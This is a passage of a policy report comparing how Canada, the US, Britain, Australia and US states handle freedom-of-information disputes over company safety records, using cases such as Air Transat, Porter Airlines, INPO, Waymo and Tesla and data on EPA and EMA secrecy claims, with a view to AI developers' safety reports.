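In the leading case, *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler tried to stop the government from releasing workforce records the company had supplied as a federal contractor. It argued that FOIA's exemptions prohibited the release. The Supreme Court held that an exemption allows an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to, so FOIA gave Chrysler no right to block the release.

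Chrysler also relied on the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute that bans unauthorized disclosure by federal employees. The D.C. Circuit later described the Act as covering "practically any commercial or financial data collected by any federal employee from any source". But the Supreme Court held that a company cannot sue under it either.

The Court did allow companies to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. That act lets courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. A release that violates the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, is contrary to law, so a company can ask a court to prevent it. This makes withholding trade secrets close to a duty for agencies, rather than just an option.

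A company bringing a reverse suit has a harder task than one in Canada's Federal Court. It has the burden of justifying secrecy, and the judge normally considers only the file the agency compiled before the lawsuit. In *TRIFID Corp. v. National Imagery and Mapping Agency* (1998), for example, the judge refused to consider sworn statements that the company had not given the agency during its review. A company can get a fresh hearing only if the agency's procedures were seriously inadequate.

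Judges also defer to the agency's predictions. In a 2002 case brought by the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, the trial judge held that the agency's forecast of the effects of disclosure only had to be as plausible as the company's. This deference has limits, as the D.C. Circuit reversed part of that ruling in 2004. Judge Merrick Garland dissented and said the majority had relied on an economic theory "of the court's own invention".

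An agency can lose in court if its file doesn't support its decision to release a company's records. In 1992, a judge permanently barred NASA from releasing McDonnell Douglas records because the agency had dismissed the company's evidence without rebutting it or gathering any of its own. In 1995, in litigation with the same company, a judge refused to let NASA fix an inadequate file, calling this "a second bite of the apple".

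The company's objection to disclosure is the most important document in the process because the company may not be able to add to its explanation in court. An AI developer needs to tell the agency what a rival could do with the information in each passage, not just write "this section is proprietary."

A company cannot sue until the agency has made a final decision to release the record, and the case ends if the requester withdraws the request. Unlike in Canada, filing the lawsuit does not automatically stop the release, so the company must persuade the agency to wait or ask the judge for an injunction before the release date.

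### How US judges test a refusal

The US has no federal commissioner who can order an agency to release a record. A requester first appeals within the agency and can ask a federal mediation office for help, but that office cannot impose a solution. The requester can then sue.

A requester who sues gets a more favorable hearing than a company does in a reverse suit, because FOIA requires the judge to decide the matter afresh and the agency to justify what it withheld. Under Reagan's order, the agency must also notify the company of the lawsuit. The company can then supply evidence or ask to join the case, as the grocers' trade association did in *Argus Leader*.

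The judge's main tool is an itemized list called a *Vaughn* index, after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 D.C. Circuit decision. The court objected that an agency could make sweeping secrecy claims about documents that only the agency had read. It required the agency to list what it was withholding and match each passage to an exemption and a reason. For the invented safety report, the agency might list three pages as "method for reducing training cost", cite Exemption 4 and explain that competitors could copy the method. The requester can then challenge an entry that is vague or covers a whole page when only a sentence seems sensitive.

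If the index and the agency's sworn statements do not settle the dispute, the judge can read the record in private. FOIA allows this review but does not require it, and judges often decide cases without it. It works best for short records and for confidentiality claims that are obviously too broad. A judge reading alone may not be able to tell whether a description of a training method is a valuable secret or something every competitor already knows.

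### Britain's decision notices

Companies have less control over the process in Britain. A code of practice advises authorities to consult them, but the Freedom of Information Act gives them no fixed period to object and no right of their own to appeal against a commissioner's decision.

The ICO's *Decision notice* (2013) concerns a request for information about a waste contract. In March 2012, someone asked Hertfordshire County Council for a report that the waste company Veolia had submitted with its bid. The report modeled the environmental effects of Veolia's proposed system. After consulting Veolia, the council refused the request, arguing that the figures would help rivals bid against the company. It confirmed the refusal after an internal review within the same month.

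The Commissioner ordered the council to release the report in January 2013. He accepted that its main sections might be commercially sensitive, but they concerned emissions, and Britain's environmental information rules do not allow authorities to withhold information about emissions on grounds of commercial confidentiality. He found that releasing the introductory sections would not harm Veolia. He had also looked at reports published by other authorities, which contained much the same kind of information.

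The council had 35 calendar days to comply. If it didn't, the Commissioner could refer the matter to the High Court, which could treat the failure as contempt of court. Under the notice, "either party" could appeal to a tribunal. This meant the requester or the council, so Veolia had to rely on the council to appeal.

### Australia and the *Aveo* decision

In Australia, unlike in Canada, a company can ask the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) to review a decision to release its information. An agency must consult a company that might reasonably want to object (OAIC, 2014). If the company objects and the agency still decides to release the information, the company can ask for a review by the agency, by the OAIC, or by both in turn. The agency must withhold the record until those rights run out. A company that does not respond when consulted loses these rights.

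Aveo, a retirement-village operator, used both kinds of review. Australia's consumer regulator began investigating the company in 2017 over the redevelopment of a Queensland village and dropped the case in 2019. On September 23, 2024, someone requested records about the outcome. *Aveo Group Limited and Australian Competition and Consumer Commission*, an account of the case by the law firm Sparke Helmore, gives the later dates. On December 4, the regulator decided to release three documents in part. Aveo asked for more redactions on January 17, 2025, lost the internal review on February 11, and then applied to the commissioner's office for review.

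Aveo argued that the documents contained serious, unproven allegations, and that publishing them would put off future residents and lower the value of existing residents' homes. The regulator accepted that release might do some harm but thought the public should be able to see why it had dropped the case. Under Australian law, Aveo had to show that the effect on its business would be unreasonable.

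Freedom of Information Commissioner Alice Linacre read the unedited documents and ruled against Aveo on November 28, 2025. She agreed that the allegations appeared unsubstantiated. But the press had already linked most of them to Aveo, and the company had answered them publicly, so she did not expect the documents to cause it significant harm. Aveo had until December 26 to appeal to a tribunal, and the regulator had to keep holding the documents in the meantime.

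The decision came 431 days after the original request and almost a year after the regulator first agreed to release the documents. Aveo lost, but its objections kept the documents private for most of that time.

### An undisputed and a disputed request, day by day

Suppose a journalist asks a Canadian department for the invented AI safety report. The table shows the latest date for each step if the department takes no extensions. In the undisputed case, the developer and its supplier don't object. In the disputed case, the developer objects and persuades the department to refuse the request, so the journalist complains to the Commissioner. The Act sets no deadline for the Commissioner's investigation, so the 300 days shown for it is an assumption. The dates aren't adjusted for public holidays.

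| Day | Undisputed request | Disputed request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The department receives the request | The department receives the request |
| 30 | It notifies the companies that it plans to release the report | It notifies the companies that it plans to release the report |
| 50 | The time for objections ends | The developer objects |
| 60 | The department confirms its decision | The department refuses the request |
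| 80 | The journalist gets the report | |
| 120 | | The journalist complains to the Commissioner |
| 420 | | The Commissioner issues a final report ordering release |
| 427 | | The law treats the department as having received the final report |
| 469 | | The time for the journalist and the department to go to court ends |
| 483 | | The developer applies to the Federal Court, which stays the order |

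The developer went to court, so the journalist must wait for the judgment and any appeal, and the Act sets no time limit for either. Without the court case, the order would have taken effect on about day 484.

The dispute could also have reached court much sooner. If the department had rejected the developer's objection on day 60, the developer would have had until day 80 to apply under section 44. The Commissioner would not have investigated, but the journalist would still have had to wait for the court. The undisputed request could also have gone faster, since a company that consents to release gives up its right to be notified.

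### Whom the delays protect

The best argument for making the requester wait is that nobody can undo a release. If a department publishes a training method and a court later decides it should have stayed secret, the developer's rivals will already know it, whereas a requester who wins after a long delay still gets the record.

But that record may be worth much less by then. AI developers replace their models quickly, so a safety report released after 16 months may describe a system that few people still use. A developer that mainly wants to avoid bad publicity about a current product could lose every stage of the dispute and still get what it wanted. Canada's automatic stay makes this easy, because a weak objection delays disclosure just as a strong one does.

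Companies have less room to delay a release in the US than in Canada, since they must present their evidence early and cannot stop a release just by filing a lawsuit. The US procedure is also harder for requesters, who must sue to get an independent ruling if their internal appeal fails. In Canada, a journalist can ask the Commissioner to investigate a refusal and read the disputed pages, without hiring a lawyer.

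Britain's procedure avoids one source of delay by leaving the company out of the appeal, but a company with a real secret then depends on how well a public authority defends that secret. Australia's procedure protects such a company better and costs less than a court case. For safety records, Australia's seems the better starting point, provided that the commissioner decides quickly and the agency releases the undisputed parts in the meantime.

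### Canada's 2026 review

The Canadian government is reviewing its Access to Information Act and published a list of possible changes in March 2026. The Information Commissioner's orders are already binding, but one possible change in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *2025 review of the Access to Information Act* would make them enforceable as court orders once registered with the Federal Court. Alberta, British Columbia and several other provinces and territories already have this rule.

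Other proposals could make orders less common. The government wants the Commissioner to emphasize mediation more, and notes that a pilot project under an earlier commissioner settled 70% of its cases that way. It would also require the Commissioner to explain each order using standard criteria, including whether the institution had the capacity to comply. Institutions have complained about the growing number of orders. In 2024–25, the Commissioner issued orders in more than half of all well-founded complaints. *Recommendations for the Review of the Access to Information Act* (2026), by FIPA, a civil liberties group in British Columbia, supports enforceable orders but warns that compulsory mediation could cause more delay. None of the proposals about the Commissioner's powers mentions the automatic stay.

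The government also suggests requiring officials to consider the public interest before they withhold records under discretionary exemptions. This would not affect the protection of company information in section 20(1), which is mandatory and has its own public-interest rule. Maynard goes further in the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *2025 Review of the Access to Information Act* (2026). She recommends that institutions have to disclose serious risks to the environment or to people's health or safety, even when an exemption applies. This would be the most important change for AI safety records, because it could require officials to reveal a serious hazard even if the passage describing it contained a trade secret.

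Parliament can also exempt company records from the normal procedure. Section 24 of the Act requires institutions to refuse access to information that certain other statutes protect, so no one has to assess whether a particular passage is commercially sensitive. Maynard warned senators about a proposal in Bill C-31, a budget bill, to extend this protection to records collected under a law on payment companies. According to the Western Standard's *Information commissioner warns Ottawa is concealing more federal records*, she said there was no evidence that all of the information would be commercially sensitive. A future AI law could include a similar clause for whatever developers submit to a regulator.

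It is unclear which changes the government will adopt. Legree reported that in October Maynard said she had been told to expect something in December or January, but did not know whether the government would amend the Act or only change administrative processes.

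## What happened when safety records went through these procedures?

Airlines, nuclear plant operators and makers of self-driving cars have fought to keep safety records from being released. Some of these disputes lasted years past the statutory deadlines. The outcome often depended on who had written the record. Canadian courts have tended to release what government inspectors wrote about a company and to protect what the company itself supplied. US courts have focused more on whether the company kept the information private and, between 1992 and 2019, on whether it had shared the information voluntarily.

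### Air Transat's pilot project

In the early 2000s, Transport Canada, the federal transport department, wanted every airline to have a safety management system, a documented process for managing risks. Air Transat volunteered to develop one as a trial at the department's request. From November 12 to 14, 2003, inspectors examined the unfinished system to see whether it worked and whether it fitted the regulations they were drafting. They wrote a 21-page report. In 2005, Transport Canada made such systems compulsory across the industry.

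Someone first requested the report in February 2004. Transport Canada consulted the airline, Air Transat, and refused the request in April, according to the Federal Court of Appeal (2019). A second request, on March 22, 2005, covered more than 600 pages. Air Transat did not object to the release of documents outside the report, but the department still withheld the report. The requester complained to the Information Commissioner in July 2005.

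The investigation took more than ten years. Air Transat submitted its arguments in January 2006 and heard nothing until July 2012, when the Commissioner's office first told it that there had been a complaint. It argued its case again in September 2012 and then heard nothing until April 2016, by which time its lawyers had closed the file twice. In the meantime, the Commissioner had recommended releasing nearly all of the report. She had no power to order this at the time, but Transport Canada, which had defended secrecy since 2004, accepted the recommendation.

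Air Transat went to court in May 2016 and won in October 2017. The trial judge found that the report consisted of trade secrets and confidential technical information. He also held that the department should have heard from the airline again before changing its mind, and that the delay was so unfair that the process had to stop. On November 20, 2019, three appeal judges unanimously overturned his decision.

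### Supplied information and inspectors' observations

The appeal depended mainly on the word "supplied", because ground (b) of Canada's section 20(1) protects confidential technical information only if the company supplied it to the government. The trial judge reasoned that the inspection had not been a normal regulatory one. The inspectors had based their remarks on what the airline told them in confidence, so in his view nobody could separate the remarks from the airline's information.

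The appeal judges found no support in earlier cases for treating a voluntary inspection differently from a compulsory one. They applied the rules from *Merck Frosst*, under which the company must prove that it supplied the information, and facts that officials gather by inspecting do not count as supplied. Whether information counts as supplied depends on its content, not on whose document it appears in. If an airline gives inspectors its procedure for checking engines, for instance, that is supplied information even when an official copies it into a government report. An inspector's remark that two mechanics skipped a step is an observation, even if the inspector learned of it from the airline's maintenance log. Apart from a few passages that Transport Canada had already agreed to redact, the judges found only observations in the report.

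The appeal judges quickly rejected the trade secret claim. The report described none of Air Transat's methods, and the airline had not pointed to a single passage that revealed one. Even if it had, they held, the trial judge should have ordered that passage redacted and the rest released.

Air Transat also argued that competitors would learn the outline of its system and how it had introduced it, which would save them the expense of working it out themselves. Judge Marc Nadon, who wrote the appeal decision, said the report revealed neither. Competitors had been required to have their own systems since 2008, and he could not see why they would want a 2003 assessment of an unfinished system. He called the airline's evidence of harm "purely speculative".

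The delay must have made that conclusion easier to reach. In 2004, when no other Canadian airline had to have such a system, an assessment of an early one might have interested a competitor. But by 2019 the report had also lost much of its value to the requester, and Nadon had "serious doubts" that it was still relevant.

The judges thought government officials had treated Air Transat "inordinately badly" in handling the case. The Commissioner's office blamed, among other things, a shortage of staff, a heavy caseload and two changes of commissioner. The judges accepted this as an explanation but not as an excuse. They saw no point in blocking the release, since anyone could file a new request for the same report. Instead, they awarded the airline its legal costs, although it had lost.

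### Porter Airlines and the three decisions

Transport Canada carried out a mandatory assessment of Porter Airlines' safety management system between May 25 and June 2, 2010. On September 28, it told the airline that someone had requested the results. The statute gave the department until October 28 to decide whether to release them, but it negotiated with Porter over redactions instead. After January, it did nothing more on the request until May. The Information Commissioner later upheld the requester's complaint about the delay.

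Transport Canada then made three decisions on the one request:

1. On May 13, 2011, it decided to release part of the report. Porter applied to the Federal Court in June.
2. On August 26, with that case still open, it decided to release more. Porter objected that the department could not do this, and the department withdrew the decision on September 16. Porter dropped its lawsuit five days later.
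3. On October 18, it again decided to release more than it had in May. Porter went back to court.

The Federal Court (2013) quashed the third decision on July 11, 2013. Judge Cecily Strickland held that an institution gets only one decision per request. The institution can change its position if the Commissioner recommends release or while a court is reviewing the decision, but neither applied in October 2011. If Transport Canada had not withdrawn its second decision, it could have argued in Porter's first lawsuit for releasing the extra passages. It also did not send Porter a new notice before making the third decision, as it should have.

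The government and the Commissioner both asked Strickland to rule on the passages anyway, since everyone had already argued about them. She agreed that this would be faster and was unlikely to hurt Porter, but refused because ruling would signal to departments that they could ignore the statute's steps whenever the result seemed good enough. By then Porter had accepted the May 2011 decision, so the department had been free to release that version since Porter dropped its first lawsuit. The requester could also complain to the Commissioner about the passages left out.

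A procedural mistake kept passages secret without any judge deciding whether they should be. The rule does have a purpose, because an affected company that has accepted a set of redactions needs to know that the department won't seek to disclose more a few months later.

### The 2014 ruling on redaction

On April 28, 2014, the Federal Court (2014) decided another case involving Porter, this time over four more requests. The published judgment has blanks where it describes what the requesters wanted, because a judge in these cases must avoid revealing the protected information. Porter argued that the documents contained only its own safety information, while the department argued that they contained only the department's opinion. Judge Donald Rennie compared their arguments to "two ships passing in the night" and thought both were wrong.

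Rennie kept Porter's safety protocols secret wherever they appeared, since otherwise the government could publish a secret by paraphrasing it. He required the department to release its conclusions about whether Porter met the regulations. He acknowledged that the two could overlap, as when an inspector gives reasons for a finding, but thought that "effective and creative redaction" could deal with it. Some findings might be impossible to state without revealing the secret behind them, but nobody had shown him an example.

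The department also argued that some of the information was no longer confidential because the department had already released it by accident. Rennie rejected this. He held that a careless release does not end confidentiality under the exemption, and he did not want to give officials a reason to be careless.

Porter warned that airlines would be less frank with inspectors if the findings became public. Rennie accepted this argument for information that airlines supply, but not for the regulator's conclusions. He reasoned that any regulated company could make the same argument, and that the law required airlines to report to the department anyway. Porter also feared losing customers. The government did not challenge the evidence of harm from Porter's chief executive, but Rennie did not accept that the findings would change which airline reasonable passengers chose.

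Air Canada lost a similar case over inspections that found it had breached aviation regulations. The judge accepted that the public might be concerned but did not consider this a reason for secrecy. "Airlines have had negative disclosures in the past", the judge remarked, according to Blacklock's Reporter.

In the hypothetical AI safety report, the prompts that defeated the safeguards would be the hardest part to classify under these rulings. Ground (b) might cover them if the developer supplied them, but if the testers wrote them, the government would need another exemption to keep them from criminals.

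### The nuclear operators' reports

US courts reached the opposite result for safety reports that nuclear operators had volunteered. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit to which they all belonged. The D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992) describes one of its main programs, which collected accounts of mishaps, including candid comments from plant employees, and sent reports on them to the industry. INPO also gave the reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on condition that the agency not share them without INPO's consent.

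The Critical Mass Energy Project, a branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, first requested documents of this kind in June 1982, along with other records in a 19-category request. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1982) withheld INPO's reports because it feared losing "a unique source" of information, but it attached a list of them. The list included 103 numbered event reports from 1981 alone. Their titles, such as "Radiation Overexposure of Maintenance Personnel" and "Complete Loss of Auxiliary Feedwater", showed the type of problem but not the plant where it happened.

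The lawsuit grew out of another request, made in 1984, when volunteered records still had to pass the 1974 test. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992), the trial judge accepted in 1986 that release would impair the NRC's ability to get such reports, so the reports passed the test. The appeal judges sent the case back in 1987 because they wanted evidence of exactly how release would impair that ability. The Department explains that INPO's handing over the reports voluntarily was not enough.

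INPO then joined the case, and in 1990 the trial judge ruled for secrecy again, this time reasoning that disclosure would make the NRC less efficient and effective, partly by creating "antagonism" (U.S. Department of Justice, *Significant New Decisions*, 1991). A panel of three appeal judges reversed that ruling too, but two of them suggested that the full court reconsider the test they had just applied.

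On August 21, 1992, the full D.C. Circuit ruled seven to four for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The majority said the government's interest in volunteered information is in continuing to receive it, while the company's is in protecting whatever it would not customarily publish, for whatever reason. Judges therefore no longer had to assess the effects of disclosing a particular report. The reports at issue stayed secret because the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations did not publish them.

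Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, wrote the dissent. The dissenters argued that the majority had departed from precedent and from the purpose of the disclosure law, and had not considered what kind of information the reports contained, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). The Supreme Court declined the requesters' petition to hear the case on March 22, 1993, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

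*Argus Leader* replaced the 1992 rule in 2019. INPO's reports would probably still count as confidential, because INPO kept them private and gave them to the NRC under a promise of secrecy. But the NRC would now also have to show foreseeable harm to INPO's commercial or financial interests, and it is less clear that a loss of candor among plant employees would count as such harm.

### Do volunteers need secrecy to keep sharing?

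Air Transat and INPO both shared safety information voluntarily, but only INPO kept its records secret. The difference is smaller than it looks, because INPO wrote its own reports, whereas government inspectors wrote the one about Air Transat. INPO's reports might well have qualified as supplied information in Canada, and in the United States, Exemption 4 would not obviously have covered the inspectors' own observations about Air Transat.

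The courts disagree about how much weight volunteering should have. The D.C. Circuit treated it as decisive, while the Canadian appeal judges found that it made no difference to whether Air Transat had supplied the information, even though the airline argued that confidentiality was inherent in taking part in the pilot project.

The best argument for the American approach is that useful safety reports depend on employees' candor. The NRC had the legal power to demand this kind of information, so it could probably have obtained some sort of report without INPO's cooperation, but it could not have forced plant workers to speak candidly. A company that is compelled to write a report, and knows the public will read it, may satisfy the law while leaving out details needed to prevent the next accident.

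That prediction is plausible, but neither case tested it. Appeal judges in *Critical Mass* twice found the evidence for it inadequate, and then the full court adopted a rule under which the agency no longer had to produce any. In Canada, safety management systems became compulsory in 2005, fourteen years before the appeal ruling on the Air Transat report, so by then the department didn't need volunteers for that purpose.

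The two cases suggest terms that both sides could accept when an AI developer agrees to let a government test its models. The government would promise to keep secret what the developer writes and shows it, and would say at the start that its own findings may become public. Some developers would refuse those terms. If a developer would share its methods but not risk publication of an official finding, it is worried about something other than its competitors.

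### Waymo's permit application

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, obtained secrecy for its records much faster. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve a manufacturer's application before the manufacturer can deploy driverless cars on public roads. In October 2021, an unidentified person or organization requested Waymo's application form, its attachments and Waymo's answers to the DMV's follow-up questions.

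The DMV let Waymo black out whatever the company considered a trade secret, then sent the redacted records to the requester. Waymo had blacked out large portions, including some of the DMV's own questions in full, according to Industry Insider. The requester objected. The DMV then invited Waymo to sue, Kennedy writes in the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology, and the company did so on January 21, 2022.

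Waymo filed a reverse suit, which seeks to stop the release of records, under California's public records law. It asked for a preliminary injunction to block release before a full trial. The withheld material included how its cars would respond to emergencies and what they would do if they were outside the area they were designed for. Waymo said that other driverless-car companies would benefit from reading it. About a month later, the court in Sacramento ruled for Waymo, letting it withhold some of its safety information, Gizmodo reported.

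The law firm O'Hagan Meyer, in *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information*, recommends the case to other regulated companies as a model. The decision came from a trial court, so other California judges do not have to follow it. Waymo's argument was stronger than Air Transat's on one point, because Waymo had written the answers itself and they concerned technology that competitors were then trying to build.

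The blacked-out questions are harder to defend, because officials wrote them and redacting only the answers can protect the company's method. A hypothetical but likely question such as "What does the car do if a sensor fails on a highway?" reveals nothing confidential, and leaving it visible would at least let the public know that the DMV had asked.

### Tesla and the Texas attorney general

In Texas, a city that wants to withhold a record asks the attorney general's office for a ruling and submits the disputed information. The affected company can write to the office to explain its objection. The attorney general has 45 business days to decide, according to Particle's *Tesla Seeks to Block Release of Austin Robotaxi Records*. If someone later asks the same city for exactly the same information, the earlier ruling still applies as long as the law and the facts have not changed, according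 to a ruling letter from the Texas Attorney General.

Tesla used this procedure before it launched its robotaxis in Austin. In February 2025, Reuters asked the city for two years of its communications with the company. On April 1, the city replied that third parties wanted it to withhold the records, and on April 7 it asked the attorney general for a ruling. Tesla's lawyer wrote to the attorney general on April 16, objecting to the release of "confidential, proprietary, competitively sensitive commercial, and/or trade secret information" in the emails, according to Reuters' *Tesla seeks to block city of Austin from releasing records* (2025).

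Tesla said that the records would reveal its "deployment procedure, process, status and strategy". According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Doesn't Want Anyone To Know What It Told Austin Officials*, Reuters answered that a plan to put unproven technology on public roads mattered enormously to Texans. When Reuters published its story on June 6, the attorney general had not yet ruled and had until the following week to do so. Tesla planned to start the service on June 12 with 10 to 20 cars. Even a prompt ruling for Reuters would have given Austin's residents almost no time to read the emails before the cars arrived.

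Particle also reported that Tesla had moved to stop the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, from releasing crash data about its Full Self-Driving feature while the agency was investigating it. A detailed account of what the software was doing during a crash might help a competitor, but the mere fact that a car hit something is bad news for the company and doesn't reveal how its technology works.

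The Texas procedure is quick because the attorney general doesn't investigate much. Tom Leatherbury, who runs a First Amendment law clinic in Dallas, told Talking Points Memo that the office has no power to find out whether records contain trade secrets. A company's letter may be the only evidence of harm, and the requester has to answer it without seeing the records. Canada's Information Commissioner, by contrast, can summon witnesses and demand documents.

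The Texas Newsroom, a group of public radio stations, asked for Governor Greg Abbott's emails with Elon Musk and paid $244.64 for the review. After the check cleared, the governor's office and Musk's company SpaceX asked the attorney general to keep the emails secret, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). SpaceX argued that release would hurt its competitive position. "You're boxing in the dark", said Bill Aleshire, a lawyer with long experience of such requests, in The Texas Tribune's *Why Greg Abbott refuses to release his emails with Elon Musk* (2025). He also said a recent Texas Supreme Court decision had left effectively no way to enforce the records law against the governor and other top officials. By November 2025, Abbott's office had released the emails with redactions.

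### What came out, and how long it took

| Dispute | Released or cleared for release | Kept secret | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Transat | Nearly all of the 21-page report | A few passages | 14 years and 8 months from the second request |
| Porter, 2010 assessment | The version in the first decision | The extra passages in the third decision | 2 years and 9 months from the notice to Porter |
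| Porter, four later requests | The regulator's conclusions | Porter's safety protocols and personal information | About 2 years in court |
| *Critical Mass* | None of the reports, though the NRC had listed the titles of earlier ones | The reports | About 9 years from the 1984 request |
| Waymo | The application, heavily redacted | What Waymo called trade secrets | About 4 months |
| Tesla in Austin | Nothing by June 6, 2025 | All the disputed emails, pending a ruling | About 4 months to that date |

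The delays had different causes. In Porter's case, the department caused most of the delay by changing its mind, and in Air Transat's, the Commissioner's office left the file inactive. The *Critical Mass* litigation lasted so long because judges kept asking for proof that nobody could supply. A deadline for the Commissioner would have helped only in Air Transat's case.

Releasing the undisputed parts first would have helped in more of these cases. By November 2005, eight months after the second Air Transat request, Transport Canada had given the requester 167 pages of the file, while 21 pages stayed in dispute for another fourteen years. An inspector who expects a dispute can make partial release easier by putting the findings and the company's methods in separate documents, so that nobody has to redact the findings to protect the methods.

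## How often do companies claim too much secrecy, and what reduces it?

Regulators of chemicals and medicines have counted how often they reject companies' secrecy claims. Court cases can't show how often companies ask for more secrecy than the law allows, because most claims never reach a judge. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) rejected 76% of the commercial redactions that drug companies proposed in the first year it published their clinical reports. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has rejected some or all of the claims in 39% of the chemical cases it has decided since 2016. Both figures cover only claims that an official examined. Companies seem to make fewer claims when each one takes more effort, although few of the comparisons isolate the effect of effort.

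### What officials found when they checked

Companies that give the EPA information on industrial chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 can claim parts of it as confidential business information. For decades, the EPA rarely questioned these claims. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in 2005 that about 95% of notices about new chemicals contained information claimed as confidential. The EPA challenged about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those. But the EPA chose claims it already suspected were improper, so the withdrawal rate is not a reliable estimate of how many other claims were improper.

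In a fairer test in 1990, the EPA challenged every claim in a batch of health and safety filings, and each time the company dropped or narrowed its claim. *Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010) describes the test, summarizing a 1992 study that the agency had commissioned. One company had concealed both its own name and the chemical's, explaining that the health effect was "highly unusual" and that it wanted to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern". Denison worked for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules, but the outcome is hard to dispute. However, the test covered only health and safety studies, which the Act largely excludes from confidentiality, so claims about manufacturing processes might have held up better.

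In 2016, Congress required the EPA to check secrecy claims routinely. The EPA must now rule within 90 days on most secrecy claims for the names of chemicals already on the market, and on at least a quarter of other claims, which it samples by taking every fourth submission. The table compares early results, reprinted by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, with those in the EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*.

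| Decision | Cases to June 2019 | Cases to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All claims approved | 523 (91%) | 6,483 (61%) |
| Some approved, some denied | 34 (6%) | 1,168 (11%) |
| All claims denied | 15 (3%), including 10 still open to appeal | 3,042 (28%) |

Companies withdrew all their claims in another 573 cases by 2025.

The rise in denials may reflect changes in how the EPA counts and reviews claims rather than worse claims by companies. In August 2021, the agency began counting each chemical in a submission as a separate case, so one badly justified filing about 50 chemicals can now add 50 denials. The early reviewers may also have been too lenient, so an approved claim is not necessarily valid. EDF found that the agency had explained 608 of 609 full approvals with the same sentence, a bare assertion that the claims met the law's requirements. EDF (2020) also argued that the EPA had approved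 claims that the Act forbids, including ones that hid the names of chemicals in reports of substantial risks. The size of the backlog is also uncertain, because the EPA's count of 17,364 cases still under review is too high to be consistent with its own total of 25,027.

In October 2016, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began publishing the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. Companies can propose blacking out information that is not already public if releasing it might undermine their legitimate economic interests. According to EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018), the agency rejected 345 of 454 such proposals and accepted the rest. Commercial redactions appeared on 134 of about 1.3 million pages.

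The agency most often rejected proposals because the company had not justified the redaction well enough. This applied to 216 proposals, but a weak justification doesn't prove that the information was harmless. In 172 cases, or 38% of all proposals, the information was already public. This is probably the safest measure of over-claiming in these counts, because it doesn't depend on predicting commercial harm. The redactions that the agency accepted covered information such as laboratory methods, development plans and contracts with suppliers.

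### Raising the cost of a claim

Under the older chemical rules, a company could often claim confidentiality by ticking a box. One remedy is to require a written justification at the time of filing. The EPA required this for new chemicals until 1982. According to Denison, companies claimed the chemical's identity as confidential in about 70% of new-chemical notices from 1979 to 1982, and in 92% by 1990.

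Dropping the rule probably contributed to that increase, but companies were also learning that the agency seldom checked. The share of substantial-risk notices containing claims rose from 15–18% in 1983–85 to 48% in 1990, even though the old rule had not covered those notices.

Companies made far fewer claims under a stricter program, the Toxics Release Inventory, which is a public register of the toxic chemicals that US facilities release. In 1988, they made 23 trade secret claims in more than 70,000 forms, Denison reports. Companies must answer six questions about each claim and certify their answers, according to EPA's *EPCRA Trade Secret Forms and Instructions*. They must submit the paperwork again every year, even if nothing has changed. A false claim can lead to civil or criminal penalties.

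But the two programs differ in other ways. The inventory allows companies to hide only a chemical's identity, and most of the substances it lists are well known, whereas a notice about a new chemical may describe a product that no rival has seen. Strict rules also don't keep the number of claims down forever. According to an EPA notice summarized in PolicyRisk's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), claims under this law increased in the 2023 and 2024 reporting years. The agency expects 55 facilities to spend 7,021 hours a year on the process, or about 128 hours each.

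Nobody has measured the effect of penalties separately from the paperwork. The argument for penalties is that without them, a company risks nothing by claiming too much, because if the claim fails it loses only secrecy it had no right to. Denison points out that under the chemicals law, companies faced no penalty for a false claim, while EPA employees could face criminal charges for releasing confidential information. That gives officials good reason to leave doubtful claims alone. Penalizing only frivolous claims, meaning those with no reasonable basis, would correct some of this imbalance without punishing honest mistakes.

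Checking a sample of claims takes less work than checking them all, and it deters companies from claiming too much secrecy if they can't predict which filings officials will pick. It also gives a fair estimate of how many unexamined claims would fail, if the regulator reports the sample's results separately. The EPA's published totals combine its one-in-four sample with its reviews of chemical names, so they can't be used to make this estimate.

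Expiry dates help remove claims that were once valid but no longer are. GAO reported that chemical companies did not object in principle to renewing their claims, as long as they had at least five years before the first renewal. Under the 2016 amendments, most claims lapse after ten years unless the company justifies them again. The first claims reached that age only in June 2026, so it is too early to know how many companies will renew theirs. Ten years would be far too long for most AI safety records.

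Another remedy, which would cost almost nothing, is to label every passage that an agency removes after consulting a company, so that readers know who might have wanted it hidden. The US watchdog group POGO proposed this in *Should Contractor FOIA Objections be Labeled?*, which describes an audit report that the Pentagon inspector general's office redacted after a contractor objected. The office said that it relied on the company to provide a sound basis for redactions.

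### Hiding less of each record

A company that has to justify withholding each passage separately can't withhold a whole report because of one sensitive paragraph. The EMA makes companies fill in a table that identifies the page and section of each proposed redaction, as its guidance shows. Quigley (2023), an EMA official, says in the presentation *Transparency* that companies must explain precisely how release would undermine their economic interest, and that the agency tells them not to black out entire paragraphs or pages.

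Companies later proposed fewer redactions. In the first year, 28 of 54 applications included at least one commercial redaction. Of the 46 Covid-related applications whose reports the agency published in 2022, only 7 included one, and the agency accepted redactions in 3 of those. The total was 21 redacted pages (EMA, 2023). Companies may have learned what the agency would accept, but Covid products were unusual because much of the information about them was already public.

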